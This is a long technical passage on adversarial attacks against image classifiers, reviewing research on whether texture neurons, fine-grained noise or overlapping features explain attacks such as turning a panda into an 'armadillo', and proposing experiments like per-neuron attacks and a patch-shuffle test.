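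Under an ℓ2 budget, each of the *n* pixels moves by ε/√n, and the activation rises by √n·ε. Ease becomes ε/(√n·σ_A), which favours neurons that read few pixels. The panda attacks in *Bluff* used an ℓ2 budget of at most 0.5, a sixth of the 3.0 above, so an advantage from covering the whole image can't explain much of what those attacks excited.

### Attacking one neuron at a time

The direct test is to attack each neuron in a layer separately, with the same budget, and compare the increase in activation between texture neurons and object and part neurons. For mixed5a, that means labelling all 832 neurons blind before attacking them. The photographs should come from many classes, since photographs of pandas alone may already excite some neurons and not others.

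Guo and colleagues found ways to strengthen such attacks. They ran each attack from 100 random starting points for 250 steps, because a single run can get stuck. They searched with twice the allowed budget, then shrank the perturbation to fit the actual budget. They cut the step size by 10% whenever progress stopped, and ran separate searches for the largest increase and the largest decrease.

If a neuron's ReLU outputs zero, the attack can maximise the ReLU's input, and the experimenter can then record the neuron's activation.

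The full recipe takes at least two billion gradient computations for mixed5a with 100 photographs. A shorter version with 50 photographs, 10 starting points and 100 steps takes about 42 million, or about six hours at 2,000 a second. The shorter version may underestimate how strongly the hard-to-attack neurons can be excited, so it is worth checking its results against the full recipe on a small sample of texture and object neurons.

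Guo and colleagues applied their measure to the last feature layer of a standard ResNet-50. On average, attacks changed a unit's activation by more than ten times its normal variation. Units in the same layer of adversarially trained networks changed far less. Many neurons in a standard network are therefore easy to excite, so a high ease score for a neuron that responds to scales would mean little unless object neurons scored much lower. Guo and colleagues did not sort the units into textures and objects, and no published study seems to have done so.

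If the budget ε is so large that almost every neuron goes past its natural peak, the differences between the groups may disappear. It is better to measure at several budgets, starting well below 0.5, and compare the curves.

Guo and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in monkey inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, and perturbed photographs to drive each site. An ℓ2 change of about 4 was enough, on average, to make a photograph from a site's least preferred category excite it as much as its favourite category did, and a change of 10 raised the response well above that. The perturbed pictures usually did not look like the favourite category. If this also holds for mixed5a, an attack can strongly excite a neuron without adding anything a person would recognise as what the neuron is named after.

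### Why Massif's ranking is a different test

*Massif* ranked its three neurons by vulnerability under an attack on the class "armadillo", not under a separate attack on each neuron, and this choice can distort the comparison. In the three-pixel example, the scales neuron rose eight times as far as the outline neuron under the attack on the class, but it would rise only four times as far (2.0 against 0.5) if each neuron were attacked separately with the same budget.

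*Massif* also doesn't divide the change by each neuron's normal variation. The analyst picked the three neurons for their resemblance to armadillo skin, so the ranking includes none for eyes, legs or faces and can't show that texture neurons rank above others.

### Easy to move or powerful once moved

Another measure has a similar name and runs in the opposite direction. Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, call a neuron sensitive if a small change in its output is enough to change the network's answer. For the last layer, the change required is

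Δ = (logit of the true class − logit of the other class) / (weight for the other class − weight for the true class)

Suppose "panda" leads "armadillo" by 6. A scales neuron's weight for "armadillo" is 0.3 higher than its weight for "panda", and an eye neuron's is 0.6 higher. If the attacker can raise the scales neuron by 16 and the eye neuron by 8, each closes 4.8 of the gap. The scales neuron is twice as easy to move, in absolute terms, but contributes no more. A high ease score can therefore explain why a neuron activates, but explaining why the attack succeeds also requires the class weights.

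Suri and Evans then searched for perturbations that make the network produce the output it would give if only one sensitive neuron had changed. These perturbations fooled a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 96% of the time with an ℓ2 budget of 3, and 98% of the time with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. On a smaller network for the tiny CIFAR-10 photographs, the same method worked only about a third of the time. The ImageNet result suggests that an attacker can cause a wrong answer by targeting almost any one influential neuron. Suri and Evans did not record what their neurons detect, so we don't know whether the texture neurons among them made better targets.

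### Whether attacks need fine detail

The argument that texture neurons are easier to excite depends on fine, faint patterns, and for years many researchers believed that attacks consist only of such patterns. They described these patterns as high-frequency. Any image is a sum of waves, in which low frequencies change slowly across the picture and high frequencies change from one pixel to the next. If perturbations were all high-frequency, blurring a network's input or compressing it as a JPEG could defend the network, and several groups tried this.

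Yin and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations are mainly high-frequency by computing the spectrum of PGD perturbations. For a standard network, the perturbations were spread about evenly over all frequencies, so they contained a larger share of high frequencies than photographs do, but also plenty of low ones. For an adversarially trained network, the perturbations were mostly low-frequency, as photographs are. The researchers also added single waves to images, and the standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. They concluded that an attacker who searched only among the low frequencies would easily find errors, so a filter that removes fine detail is no defence.

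Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, ran that search on ImageNet. They restricted the attacker to 18% of the frequency components: the lowest, the middle, the highest or a random set. Low frequencies worked best of the four, even against a standard network, though an unrestricted attack did better there. Against adversarially trained networks, the low-frequency attack often beat the unrestricted one, and these networks were about as vulnerable to it as the standard network. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) had already reported near-optimal attacks from searching only the low frequencies. Sharma and colleagues note that people can see low-frequency perturbations at ε = 16/255.

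Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, attributed some of the disagreement to the choice of dataset. The early experiments mostly used CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, and attacks on standard networks there did concentrate in the high frequencies. On ImageNet, attacks concentrated in the low to middle frequencies, and adversarial training strengthened this pattern. The results were the same with a second network design and with ℓ2 attacks. InceptionV1 was trained on ImageNet, so the ImageNet results are the relevant ones for the panda.

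Later work has complicated the account without bringing the old belief back:

- *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) finds that the spectrum depends on the model as well as the dataset.
- *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) places large perturbations in the finer parts of the low-frequency bands.
- *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) filtered finished attacks. In convolutional networks the middle and high frequencies did the damage, and in transformers the low and middle ones.
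- *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that attacks on a standard ImageNet transformer use fewer high frequencies than attacks on its CIFAR-10 counterpart.
- *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) attacked models that answer questions about images, with ε = 8/255. Low-frequency attacks succeeded 79% of the time and high-frequency ones 82%.

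Attacks on convolutional networks often use high frequencies but don't need them. This doesn't show that attacks can do without texture, because textures can have lower frequencies too. Scales that repeat every 8 pixels make 28 waves across a 224-pixel image, a quarter of the 112 waves in the finest possible pattern. This is about where Maiya and colleagues found the ImageNet attacks. Even the "low-frequency" attacks by Sharma and colleagues could include waves as short as 4.7 pixels, which is fine enough to draw scales. But eyes, ears and the edges of legs also contain waves of this length, so the spectrum of a perturbation can't show which kind of neuron it excites.

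### Texture and shape attacks in a simulated house

*Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) compared texture and shape attacks under the same constraint. The target was a program that moves through a simulated house and answers questions such as which room the chessboard is in. The attacker could alter either the surface patterns of the furniture or its three-dimensional shape, but neither attack could change any pixel of the resulting picture by more than 32/255. When the program started 30 steps from the object in question, its accuracy was 44.19% without an attack, 27.14% under shape attacks and 4.26% under texture attacks.

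This is weaker evidence than it looks for the view that texture is easier to attack, because the texture attacker has many more ways to change the image within the same limit. An attacker who controls a sofa's surface can choose the colour of every patch separately, while one who controls only its shape has to change pixels by bending the sofa, which mostly affects its edges and shading.

A study by Liu and colleagues weakens this objection. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw 30 objects in both versions and identified 83.3% of those with altered textures but only 32.7% of those with altered shapes. The shape changes confused people much more than the texture changes did, yet they confused the classifier less. That fits a classifier that relies on texture more than people do. But the experiment did not measure any neurons, so it can't show whether texture attacks succeed because texture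 neurons are easy to excite or because the classifier's answer depends on them. The budget was also 16 times the 2/255 used above, so the result may not hold for perturbations as faint as those in the panda pictures.

*Defective Convolutional Networks* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2019) tries to make networks harder to attack by weakening their use of texture. It argues that texture is redundant and therefore easy to tamper with, while shape is compact and harder to change. The method permanently switches off most positions in a network's early layers, chosen at random, so that the network cannot detect fine patterns accurately. The resulting network relied less on texture and resisted attacks better, but the main experiments used attacks computed on other networks. Such attacks may fail because the new network is built differently, so attacks made with full access to it would be a more reliable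 test.

### More texture neurons but less reliance on texture

Chen and colleagues found that adversarial training increased the number of texture detectors, the result that fits the ease explanation least well. If texture neurons were fragile by nature, a network that learns to resist attacks should end up with fewer of them. They trained three network designs on images attacked with an ℓ2 budget of 3 and compared each with its standard version. The adversarially trained GoogLeNet had 34% more texture detectors and 102% more colour detectors, but 20% fewer detectors for objects and 26% fewer for parts of objects. About 15% of all the neurons they examined had changed to simpler roles, such as detecting texture or colour.

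Yet on pictures with conflicting cues, all three designs now preferred shape.

| Before → after adversarial training | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape answers on conflicting cues | 26% → 65% | 25% → 66% | 22% → 70% |
| Accuracy under PGD attack | 0.2% → 22% | 0.1% → 31% | 0.4% → 36% |
| Mean total variation of the filters | 110.2 → 63.6 | 36.5 → 22.8 | 18.4 → 20.0 |
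| Accuracy with random noise added | 11% → 56% | 56% → 27% | 46% → 34% |

A network with more texture neurons can therefore rely less on texture. This also happened without adversarial training, in the network that Geirhos's group had trained only on repainted images. That network also preferred shape, and it had more texture and colour detectors than a standard ResNet-50. After further training on ordinary ImageNet photographs, it went back to preferring texture and had fewer texture detectors.

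Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation by switching off one neuron at a time and counting which answers changed. Switching off a texture neuron changed nearly twice as many texture answers as shape answers in the standard AlexNet, but about equal numbers of each in the adversarially trained version. The texture neurons in the adversarially trained version seem to detect simple patterns, such as stripes and bands, that help with recognizing shapes as much as textures.

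That makes the extra 34% harder to interpret. A neuron that no longer matches a dog or a car and responds to any set of parallel edges may be labeled "striped" because Network Dissection has no simpler label for it. The adversarially trained network may have more detectors for simple patterns but no more detectors for surfaces such as skin.

### Is it texture or fine-grained noise?

Chen and colleagues suggest that adversarial training helps because it makes the filters smoother. They measured smoothness with total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights and is lower for smoother filters. Total variation fell by more than a third in GoogLeNet after adversarial training. In AlexNet, random noise made the first layer's activation maps visibly rougher in the standard network but hardly changed them in the adversarially trained one.

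This suggests a different explanation of the panda. The weak point might be filters that let fine-grained noise through, rather than the detection of texture, and scales neurons might simply be downstream of such filters.

Smoothness alone doesn't make a neuron harder to excite. In a row of four pixels, for example, a jagged filter might have the weights +1, −1, +1, −1 and a smooth one +1, +1, −1, −1. A perturbation of +ε, −ε, +ε, −ε raises the jagged filter's sum by 4ε and leaves the smooth one's unchanged. But an attacker who knows about the smooth filter can use the coarser pattern +ε, +ε, −ε, −ε, which raises its sum by 4ε too. The smooth filter still protects the neuron because coarser patterns vary more in ordinary photographs, so the same rise of 4ε is smaller relative to the neuron's normal variation.

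The table above gives two reasons to doubt that blocking fine noise is the main mechanism. The weaker one is that ResNet-50 became the most resistant of the three to attacks even though the mean total variation of its filters went up slightly. This isn't decisive, because its first layer, where pixel noise enters, did become smoother. The stronger reason is that only AlexNet became better at classifying images with random noise, while GoogLeNet became much worse. The frequency results also cast doubt on this mechanism, because an attacker on ImageNet doesn't need the finest patterns.

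On balance, the evidence favours a weakness to faint patterns at several scales over a weakness specific to texture neurons. A network that resists attacks can have many texture neurons, and Guo and colleagues found that the activations of units in a ResNet-50 trained with the same budget of 3 are much harder to change. This is an inference from two separate studies, since Chen and colleagues didn't attack individual neurons and Guo and colleagues didn't label theirs.

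The single-neuron test could settle whether texture neurons are easier to excite than others if the experimenter also varies the network and the frequencies that the attacker may use. The experimenter should group the neurons by the scale of their preferred pattern as well as by label, so that neurons for broad stripes and neurons for fine mesh are in different groups.

| Measurement | If detecting texture is the weak point | If fine-grained noise is the weak point |
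| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard network, all frequencies | Texture neurons are easier to excite than object neurons, including those for coarse textures | Neurons for fine patterns are easier to excite, whatever their label |
| Standard network, short waves removed | Texture neurons keep most of their lead | The lead mostly disappears |
| Adversarially trained network | Texture neurons still lead object neurons | The two groups are about equally hard to excite |

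To remove the short waves, the attacker should filter the gradient at every step, as Maiya and colleagues did. A perturbation that is filtered only once it is finished may lose its effect for reasons unrelated to the neuron. The budget should be ℓ2, because under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker takes the sign of the filtered gradient, which turns smooth waves into square ones and restores some of the fine detail that the filter removed.

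## How to test what the perturbation itself contains

One can study a perturbation as a separate image, without the panda photograph. Magnified until it is visible, a perturbation made for one photograph and one network usually looks like coloured static. It might still contain an armadillo's scales, in a form too faint or jumbled for people to see. One can test this by checking whether another network can learn anything about armadillos from it.

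### Training a network on wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues did this in 2019, in the experiment behind their claim that perturbations carry useful but fragile patterns. They trained an ordinary classifier and used it to build a new training set:

1. Take a training photograph *x* and choose a wrong class *t* for it.
2. Use PGD to find a small perturbation δ that makes the classifier assign x + δ to *t*.
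3. Put x + δ into the new set with the label *t*.
4. After doing this for every photograph, train a new network from scratch on the new set and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

Every label in the new set looks wrong to a person. If the experiment included pandas and armadillos, the new network might learn "armadillo" from images that look like pandas, and would then have to recognise real armadillos.

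Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong class in two ways. With random targets, a picture's visible content gives almost no information about its label. With fixed targets, each class always gets the same wrong label, so every panda becomes an "armadillo" and every armadillo becomes, say, a "teapot". A network that learned from the visible content would then label real pandas as armadillos and score close to zero on the test.

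| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give accuracies of about 10% and 11%. In the fixed version, anything the new network learned that helps on the test must have come from the perturbations. If the perturbations were only quirks of the first classifier, the new network might have learned them but would still have done poorly on ordinary photographs, which don't contain them. The perturbations towards "cat" must therefore share something with real photographs of cats.

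The experiment also helps explain why an attack computed on one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target set. Attacks on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from this set, as one would expect if those designs pick up the same fragile patterns as the original.

### What the critics found

The perturbations may contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by only 0.1. Under random labels, the feature starts out unrelated to the label. The attack then moves it 0.1 towards cat in every picture labelled "cat", and a network can learn from that small difference. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% on clean CIFAR-10 photographs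 with the random-target set, but only 6.8%, worse than guessing, with the fixed-target set. He compares the 23.5% with an accuracy of 88%, but that figure is for restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so leakage could matter more than his comparison suggests. This doesn't undermine the fixed-target result, because there the robust features point to the wrong class and a small perturbation can't reverse them.

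A different objection is that an attack can succeed without any useful pattern. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, changed PGD so that each step made one network more likely to give the wrong answer while keeping ten similar networks correct. His perturbations fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for ordinary PGD. But they fooled a newly trained network into the same answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. The new network classified 23.7% of clean photographs correctly after training on PGD's perturbations, but only 2.5% after training on his, because it had learned the visible content under the wrong labels.

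Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such attacks, so it is fairly well settled that PGD's perturbations usually contain useful patterns but an attack doesn't need them. A test on the panda would use Nakkiran's method to make an armadillo perturbation for InceptionV1 and measure the scales neuron's activation. If the activation rises as much as it does under PGD, the rise doesn't depend on patterns that other networks associate with armadillos. If the attack succeeds but the activation hardly changes, the rise under PGD probably comes from the useful part of the perturbation.

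Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile pattern to learn. Each image was all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and about a tenth of the labels were wrong. A classifier could tolerate a change of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1, but a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Some weaknesses therefore come from how a network learns, even when the images contain no fragile pattern to exploit.

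Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) come closest to addressing texture in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. They suggest that many fragile features respond to small pieces of larger patterns that people recognise. To test this, they built pictures in which only robust features could help a network classify them. For each test photograph, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated picture until an adversarially trained network responded to both the same way. They then gave these pictures to networks trained only on relabelled perturbations.

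If fragile and robust features were unrelated, such networks should do no better than chance. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, they were right 24.6% of the time after training with random targets and 21.8% with fixed ones, about twice chance. On CIFAR-10, they were right 22.1% and 12.8% of the time, and the second figure is barely above the 10% chance level. (These results are for images made with a network trained against ℓ2 attacks of size 0.25; other sizes gave similar results.) The evidence that the two kinds of features overlap is therefore decent on ImageNet but thin on CIFAR-10.

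Springer and colleagues illustrate this idea with a hypothetical example, the texture of a dog's nose, which could be a fragile part of a robust feature for the whole dog. A fragment of armour could play the same role for an armadillo. But they didn't examine what the pieces in their perturbations looked like.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* disputes that the fragile patterns are generally useful. It tests them with three learning methods that don't use labels: matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. Its dataset differs from the relabelled one. An optimiser alters an unrelated image until a standard network responds to it as it would to a particular photograph, and the image is given that photograph's label. For each learning method, the paper divides the accuracy on these images by the accuracy on the original photographs,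 and it reports the lowest ratio across four methods. On CIFAR-10 this is 0.307 for fragile features and 0.791 for robust ones. Attacks also transferred well between different network designs trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same.

The paper concludes that fragile features are shortcuts that work for one way of learning. InceptionV1 learned from labels, so it could still rely heavily on such a shortcut to recognise armadillos. The result is stronger evidence about what the patterns are. A visible pattern of scales should help any method that learns from pictures, including one that fills in missing patches. If the fragile patterns were mostly ordinary textures, we would expect them to carry over between methods better than they do.

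*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), a study of how to make a network forget part of its training data, uses a version of this experiment. An already trained ResNet-18 went through 20 more rounds of training on perturbed images with the wrong labels. Its test accuracy held up, unlike in comparison runs on other constructed datasets. This is weaker evidence for useful patterns than the original experiment, because the network already gave those wrong labels to those images, so the extra training had little to correct. Gorton and Lewis (2025) explain the original result by interference between overlapping features.

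None of these experiments shows that the patterns are textures. In Nakkiran's example, an attack that turns a dog into a plane may just make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. A blue tint isn't a texture, but it would help a new network recognise planes. A network trained on the relabelled set has learned from perturbations alone, so one could remove texture, global shape or colour from clean photographs and see which removal lowers its accuracy most. If it depends on texture much more than an ordinary network does, texture makes up much of what the perturbations contain. The fixed-target version of restricted ImageNet would suit this test best, since it excludes leakage and the network trained on it reaches 64.4% accuracy, which leaves room to measure a drop.

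### Patterns that people can recognise

People can sometimes tell which class an attack targeted, even though most perturbations look like static. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a study in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer would give each one. They did well above chance on most of the images.

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, averaged perturbations to look for recognisable content. They took 200 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, made ten copies of each with slight random noise, and attacked every copy on 270 different networks. The average of the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph showed shapes that no single perturbation did, such as the outline of a shark or a frog. They attribute this to each network adding its own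 noise and picking up only some of the relevant features, so that averaging removes the noise and combines the features.

Volunteers who saw only the averaged perturbations picked the right class out of 20 in 80.7% of cases, compared with 5% expected from guessing. A network that was not used to make the perturbations classified 56.0% of them correctly, but only 5.5% of those made with a single network.

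Menn and colleagues then cut the averaged perturbations along the object's outline. They set every pixel change to the same size, 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and added either the inner or the outer part to the photograph. Four networks classified 81.8% of the untouched photographs correctly. The inner part reduced accuracy to between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack method, and the outer part only to between 61% and 69%, although it covered more of the picture. In a run without the added noise, they raised the change to 0.1 per pixel. The inner part then reduced accuracy to 11.3%, while accuracy with the outer part levelled off at about 61%.

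The averaged patterns have recognisable outlines and work best where the object is, but this is weaker evidence against a purely textural account than it seems. Menn and colleagues use "contour" for everything inside the outline, including fur and scales, so their comparison separates object from background but not shape from texture. The attacks were also untargeted, and the recognisable shape was a kind of negative of the original object, which lowers the contrast of its important features. An attack meant to hide an object has to act on that object, whether it changes the texture or the outline.

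Averaging perturbations across networks also weakens textures. Suppose all 270 networks add the same fine stripes to a photograph, each at a different offset. Light stripes from one network fall on dark stripes from another, so the average keeps only about 1/√270, or 6%, of their strength. An outline survives because the object's edge is in the same place for every network. Perturbations that each contain a scaly texture could therefore average out to a plain silhouette.

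The targeted examples are closer to the panda example. In the averaged attack from "Siamese cat" to "tiger", the fur turned more orange, the stripes became more pronounced and the blue eyes turned orange. From "hen" to "cock", the crest grew larger and redder. Stripes are a texture, a crest is a body part and orange is a colour, so the attack seems to use whatever separates the two classes. But Menn and colleagues deliberately chose closely related pairs. For very different classes, such as a car and a snake, there are many different ways to make the change, and the patterns cancel out in the average. Pandas and armadillos are probably different enough for this to be a problem.

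### One pattern for almost every photograph

An attacker can also look for a single perturbation that works on most photographs. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built such patterns by going through 10,000 training images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed to change an image's label, they added the smallest extra change that did, then shrank the total to keep it within 10 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255. The patterns changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of the validation images, depending on the network, with 78.9% for GoogLeNet, the network in the panda example.

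A universal perturbation can't be fitted to any one object, because the objects in the photographs differ and appear in different places, so its effect must come from the pattern itself. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran their method five times on GoogLeNet, with the images in a different order each time, the resulting patterns looked alike but differed pixel by pixel, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.1 between any two. Two photographs of the same fabric taken from slightly different positions would also look alike but differ pixel by pixel.

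The patterns also tend to push images towards a few classes that nobody chose in advance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues think these classes occupy large regions of the space of possible images. Another possibility is that networks recognise these classes by texture. One could check this by ranking the classes by how much they depend on texture.

Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, noticed that universal perturbations look like procedural noise, the patterns that graphics software computes to give surfaces a natural texture. One kind, Gabor noise, adds up many copies of a small striped blob:

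g(x, y) = exp(−πσ²(x² + y²)) · cos( (2π/λ)(x cos ω + y sin ω) )

σ sets the size of the blob, λ sets the distance between its stripes, and ω sets their direction. The software scatters the copies at random points, so the result has a uniform texture and no part has to be in a particular place. Making the pattern requires no access to the network and no gradient.

On 5,000 ImageNet photographs and five networks, noise patterns with randomly chosen settings changed more than half of the predictions on average, far more than random pixel noise of the same ℓ∞ size did. The most effective single patterns fooled a network on up to 90% of the images. In one example, a network classified a picture as a tabby cat with 71% probability, but after the noise was added its top prediction was "shower curtain", with "quilt" third. Both are fabrics, which suggests that the network responded to the pattern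 as a surface, but a single picture is weak evidence.

These attacks are the best evidence that adding texture is enough to make a classifier fail. They are weaker evidence about the panda, because they only have to produce some wrong answer. A strong pattern over the whole picture can keep the classifier from recognizing the panda without making anything look like an armadillo. The attacks also use a much larger budget. Changing each of InceptionV1's 150,528 input values by 10/255 makes a total ℓ2 change of about 15, which is 30 times the largest budget in the panda attacks in *Bluff*.

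A perturbation's textured look is also weak evidence of what the attacked network recognises. Deng and Karam (2020), in *A Study for Universal Adversarial Attacks on Texture Recognition*, computed universal perturbations against networks that classify textures and materials instead of objects. The best attack on each of six datasets had a fooling rate above 80%, and most of the patterns again looked like dense textures. If perturbations for object classifiers and texture classifiers look alike, the resemblance probably comes largely from the networks' shared design and pretraining on ImageNet.

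### Transferring the texture of the target class

If a class depends on its texture, an attacker should be able to reach it by adding that texture deliberately. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, took an image of the target class and altered the victim image to match its texture statistics. For two neighbouring layers of a network, the statistics are

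Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ fᵢ(p) · hⱼ(p)

where fᵢ(p) is the activation of neuron *i* in the earlier layer at position *p*, and hⱼ(p) is that of neuron *j* in the later layer, enlarged to the same grid. Each entry measures how often two neurons are active together. Because the sum runs over all positions, it discards where in the picture this happens, which makes it a reasonable definition of texture. The attack succeeded on 98% to 99.8% of attempts, depending on the network and on the weight given to texture.

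This doesn't prove that texture carries the class, because the attacker minimised a weighted sum of the texture mismatch and the ordinary classification loss for the target. Bhattad and colleagues kept the classification term small, but the attack also succeeded when they took the texture from a randomly chosen image of any class, so that term must have done much to move the prediction toward the target. The perturbations also had no size limit. Running the attack without the classification term would show what the target's texture can do alone.

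In the same study, an attack that only recoloured the image worked just as well, succeeding at least 99.7% of the time. When its colours were unconstrained, they often matched the target class, such as green for "golf cart".

### Shuffling the perturbation

The shuffle test checks a perturbation for texture without requiring anyone to recognise anything in it. Let δ be an ordinary PGD perturbation from "panda" to "armadillo", and π(δ) the same perturbation with its square patches in random order. Shuffling leaves the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes of δ unchanged. Then compute the share of the effect that survives:

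R = [ s(x + π(δ)) − s(x) ] / [ s(x + δ) − s(x) ]

Here *s* is first the armadillo logit and then the average activation of a texture neuron such as 223. If the logit is 2 for the clean panda, 14 after the attack and 11 after shuffling, then R = (11 − 2)/(14 − 2) = 0.75. With many photographs and shuffles, it is safer to sum the numerators and denominators separately before dividing, because a neuron whose activation barely changed can produce a very large ratio.

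Patches of 32 pixels are a good starting point because one step on mixed5a's 7 by 7 grid is 32 pixels of the input, so the patches move by whole steps and stay aligned with the network's internal grids. They can also hold four repeats of a pattern of scales 8 pixels wide. Repeating the test with patches of 16, 8 and 4 pixels shows at what size the effect breaks down. For a texture, it should last until the patches are about as small as the pattern.

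| Armadillo logit after shuffling | Texture neurons after shuffling | What it would mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays high | Stay high | The attack works through small patterns that can go anywhere, as the texture explanation predicts |
| Falls | Stay high | The perturbation contains texture, but texture alone doesn't produce the armadillo answer |
| Stays high | Fall | The attack works through something else that is local, such as colour or small body parts |
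| Falls | Fall | The effect depends on where the pieces are, because of large shapes, a close fit to this photograph or interference |

Even the top row doesn't prove that the perturbation contains texture. An armadillo's claw or eye might fit inside a 32-pixel patch and work equally well in a new place, so the results for smaller patches matter. The second row is ambiguous too, because networks can also use texture neurons to recognise shapes, as Chen and colleagues found. An attack might need its texture neurons to be active in the right places, and shuffling would then lower the logit while their average activation stayed high.

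The bottom row is the hardest to interpret, particularly at small budgets. For a very small ℓ2 perturbation along the logit's gradient *g*, the surviving share is

R ≈ g · π(g) / ‖g‖²

which is the cosine similarity between the gradient and its own shuffled version. Imagine that *g* consists of fine stripes all over the picture, with a different offset in each region. A patch helps if its light stripes land where the gradient is positive, and does harm if they land where it is negative. Over many patches these effects cancel, and R comes out near zero for a perturbation made of nothing but texture. A larger budget should help, because a strong enough pattern can excite a texture neuron wherever its stripes fall. The experimenter should therefore scale δ up in steps, from the 0.5 used on the pandas towards the 15 of the universal perturbations, and watch whether R rises.

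Shuffling also creates seams between patches and moves pieces that PGD had fitted to black fur onto white fur or bamboo. Shuffling two other perturbations in the same way would show how much this damage matters. One is Gabor noise, which is certainly a texture, and the other is a perturbation that depends on arrangement, such as one that excites a neuron for whole faces. If the armadillo perturbation keeps about as much of its effect as the Gabor noise does, it behaves like a texture.

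An attack can also be designed to find pieces that work in any order. At each PGD step, the attacker shuffles the current perturbation in, say, 20 random ways, computes the gradient for each version, undoes the shuffle on each gradient and averages the results. If this attack reaches "armadillo" with only a slightly larger budget than ordinary PGD, small movable patterns are enough to produce that label. If it needs ten times the budget, ordinary attacks on the panda probably rely on position. Running both attacks towards "hourglass" or another class with a distinctive outline would test the texture explanation's prediction that such classes need a larger increase in budget.

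The relabelling experiment can be extended in the same way, by shuffling the patches of each training image's perturbation before adding it back, keeping the fixed wrong labels, and training a new network. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so patches 8 pixels wide would give 16 pieces per image. If accuracy on clean photographs stays near the original 43.7%, the useful patterns are small and work anywhere in the image. If it drops towards zero, the new network has relied on the visible content, and the patterns learned in the original experiment depended on their position in the image.

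## How to test for interference between overlapping features

If shuffling the pieces of a perturbation destroys its effect, interference is one possible reason. Interference depends on how a network arranges its features, so a stricter test is whether someone who knows that arrangement can predict from clean photographs which neurons an attack will excite.

In a layer with superposition, the reading of feature *j* is its own activation plus interference. The interference is the sum of the other features' activations, each weighted by that feature's overlap with *j*. The overlap is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite directions.

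### How small pushes add up

Suppose that *n* other features each overlap with the "scales" feature by 0.05, some positively and some negatively. An attacker has an ℓ2 budget of *b* to spend on them and gives each an equal share, b/√n. If the attacker raises the features with positive overlap and lowers the ones with negative overlap, every push increases the scales reading, and the total is

n × (b/√n) × 0.05 = 0.05 · b · √n

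With 100 such features, the reading rises by 0.5*b*. With 400, it rises by *b*, as much as the attacker would gain by using the whole budget on the scales feature itself. Pushes with random signs would mostly cancel, and their total would typically stay near 0.05*b* regardless of the number of features.

How much overlap helps the attacker therefore depends on the number of features per neuron. If *M* features share a layer of *m* neurons and their directions are spread as evenly as possible, the attacker can push any one of them up to √(M/m) times as far as without overlap. If mixed5a stored 8,320 features in its 832 neurons, that would be about 3.2 times as far, but nobody knows how many it stores. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can push each feature separately and with equal ease, which is not true when the attacker changes pixels.

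### A third class that may or may not take part

The number of features per neuron doesn't determine which of them an attack will disturb. Stevinson and colleagues show this with two small models that each represent three classes as directions in a plane. In both models, class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1). Class 3 is between them at (0.71, 0.71) in model A, but at (0.71, −0.71) in model B.

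For an attack from class 1 to class 2, the target direction minus the source direction is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The best attack changes each class's input in proportion to the overlap between that class's direction and this difference. For class 3, the overlap is −0.71 + 0.71 = 0 in model A and −0.71 − 0.71 = −1.41 in model B.

| | Overlap of class 3 with class 1 | Overlap of class 3 with class 2 | Best change to the three inputs | Gain of class 2 over class 1, per unit of budget |
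| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.71 | 0.71 | (−1, 1, 0) | 1.41 |
| Model B | 0.71 | −0.71 | (−1, 1, −1.41) | 2.00 |

Models A and B both represent three classes in two dimensions, but the attacker changes the input for class 3 only in model B. There, it changes that input more than the inputs for the other two classes, and the attack works better for class 3.

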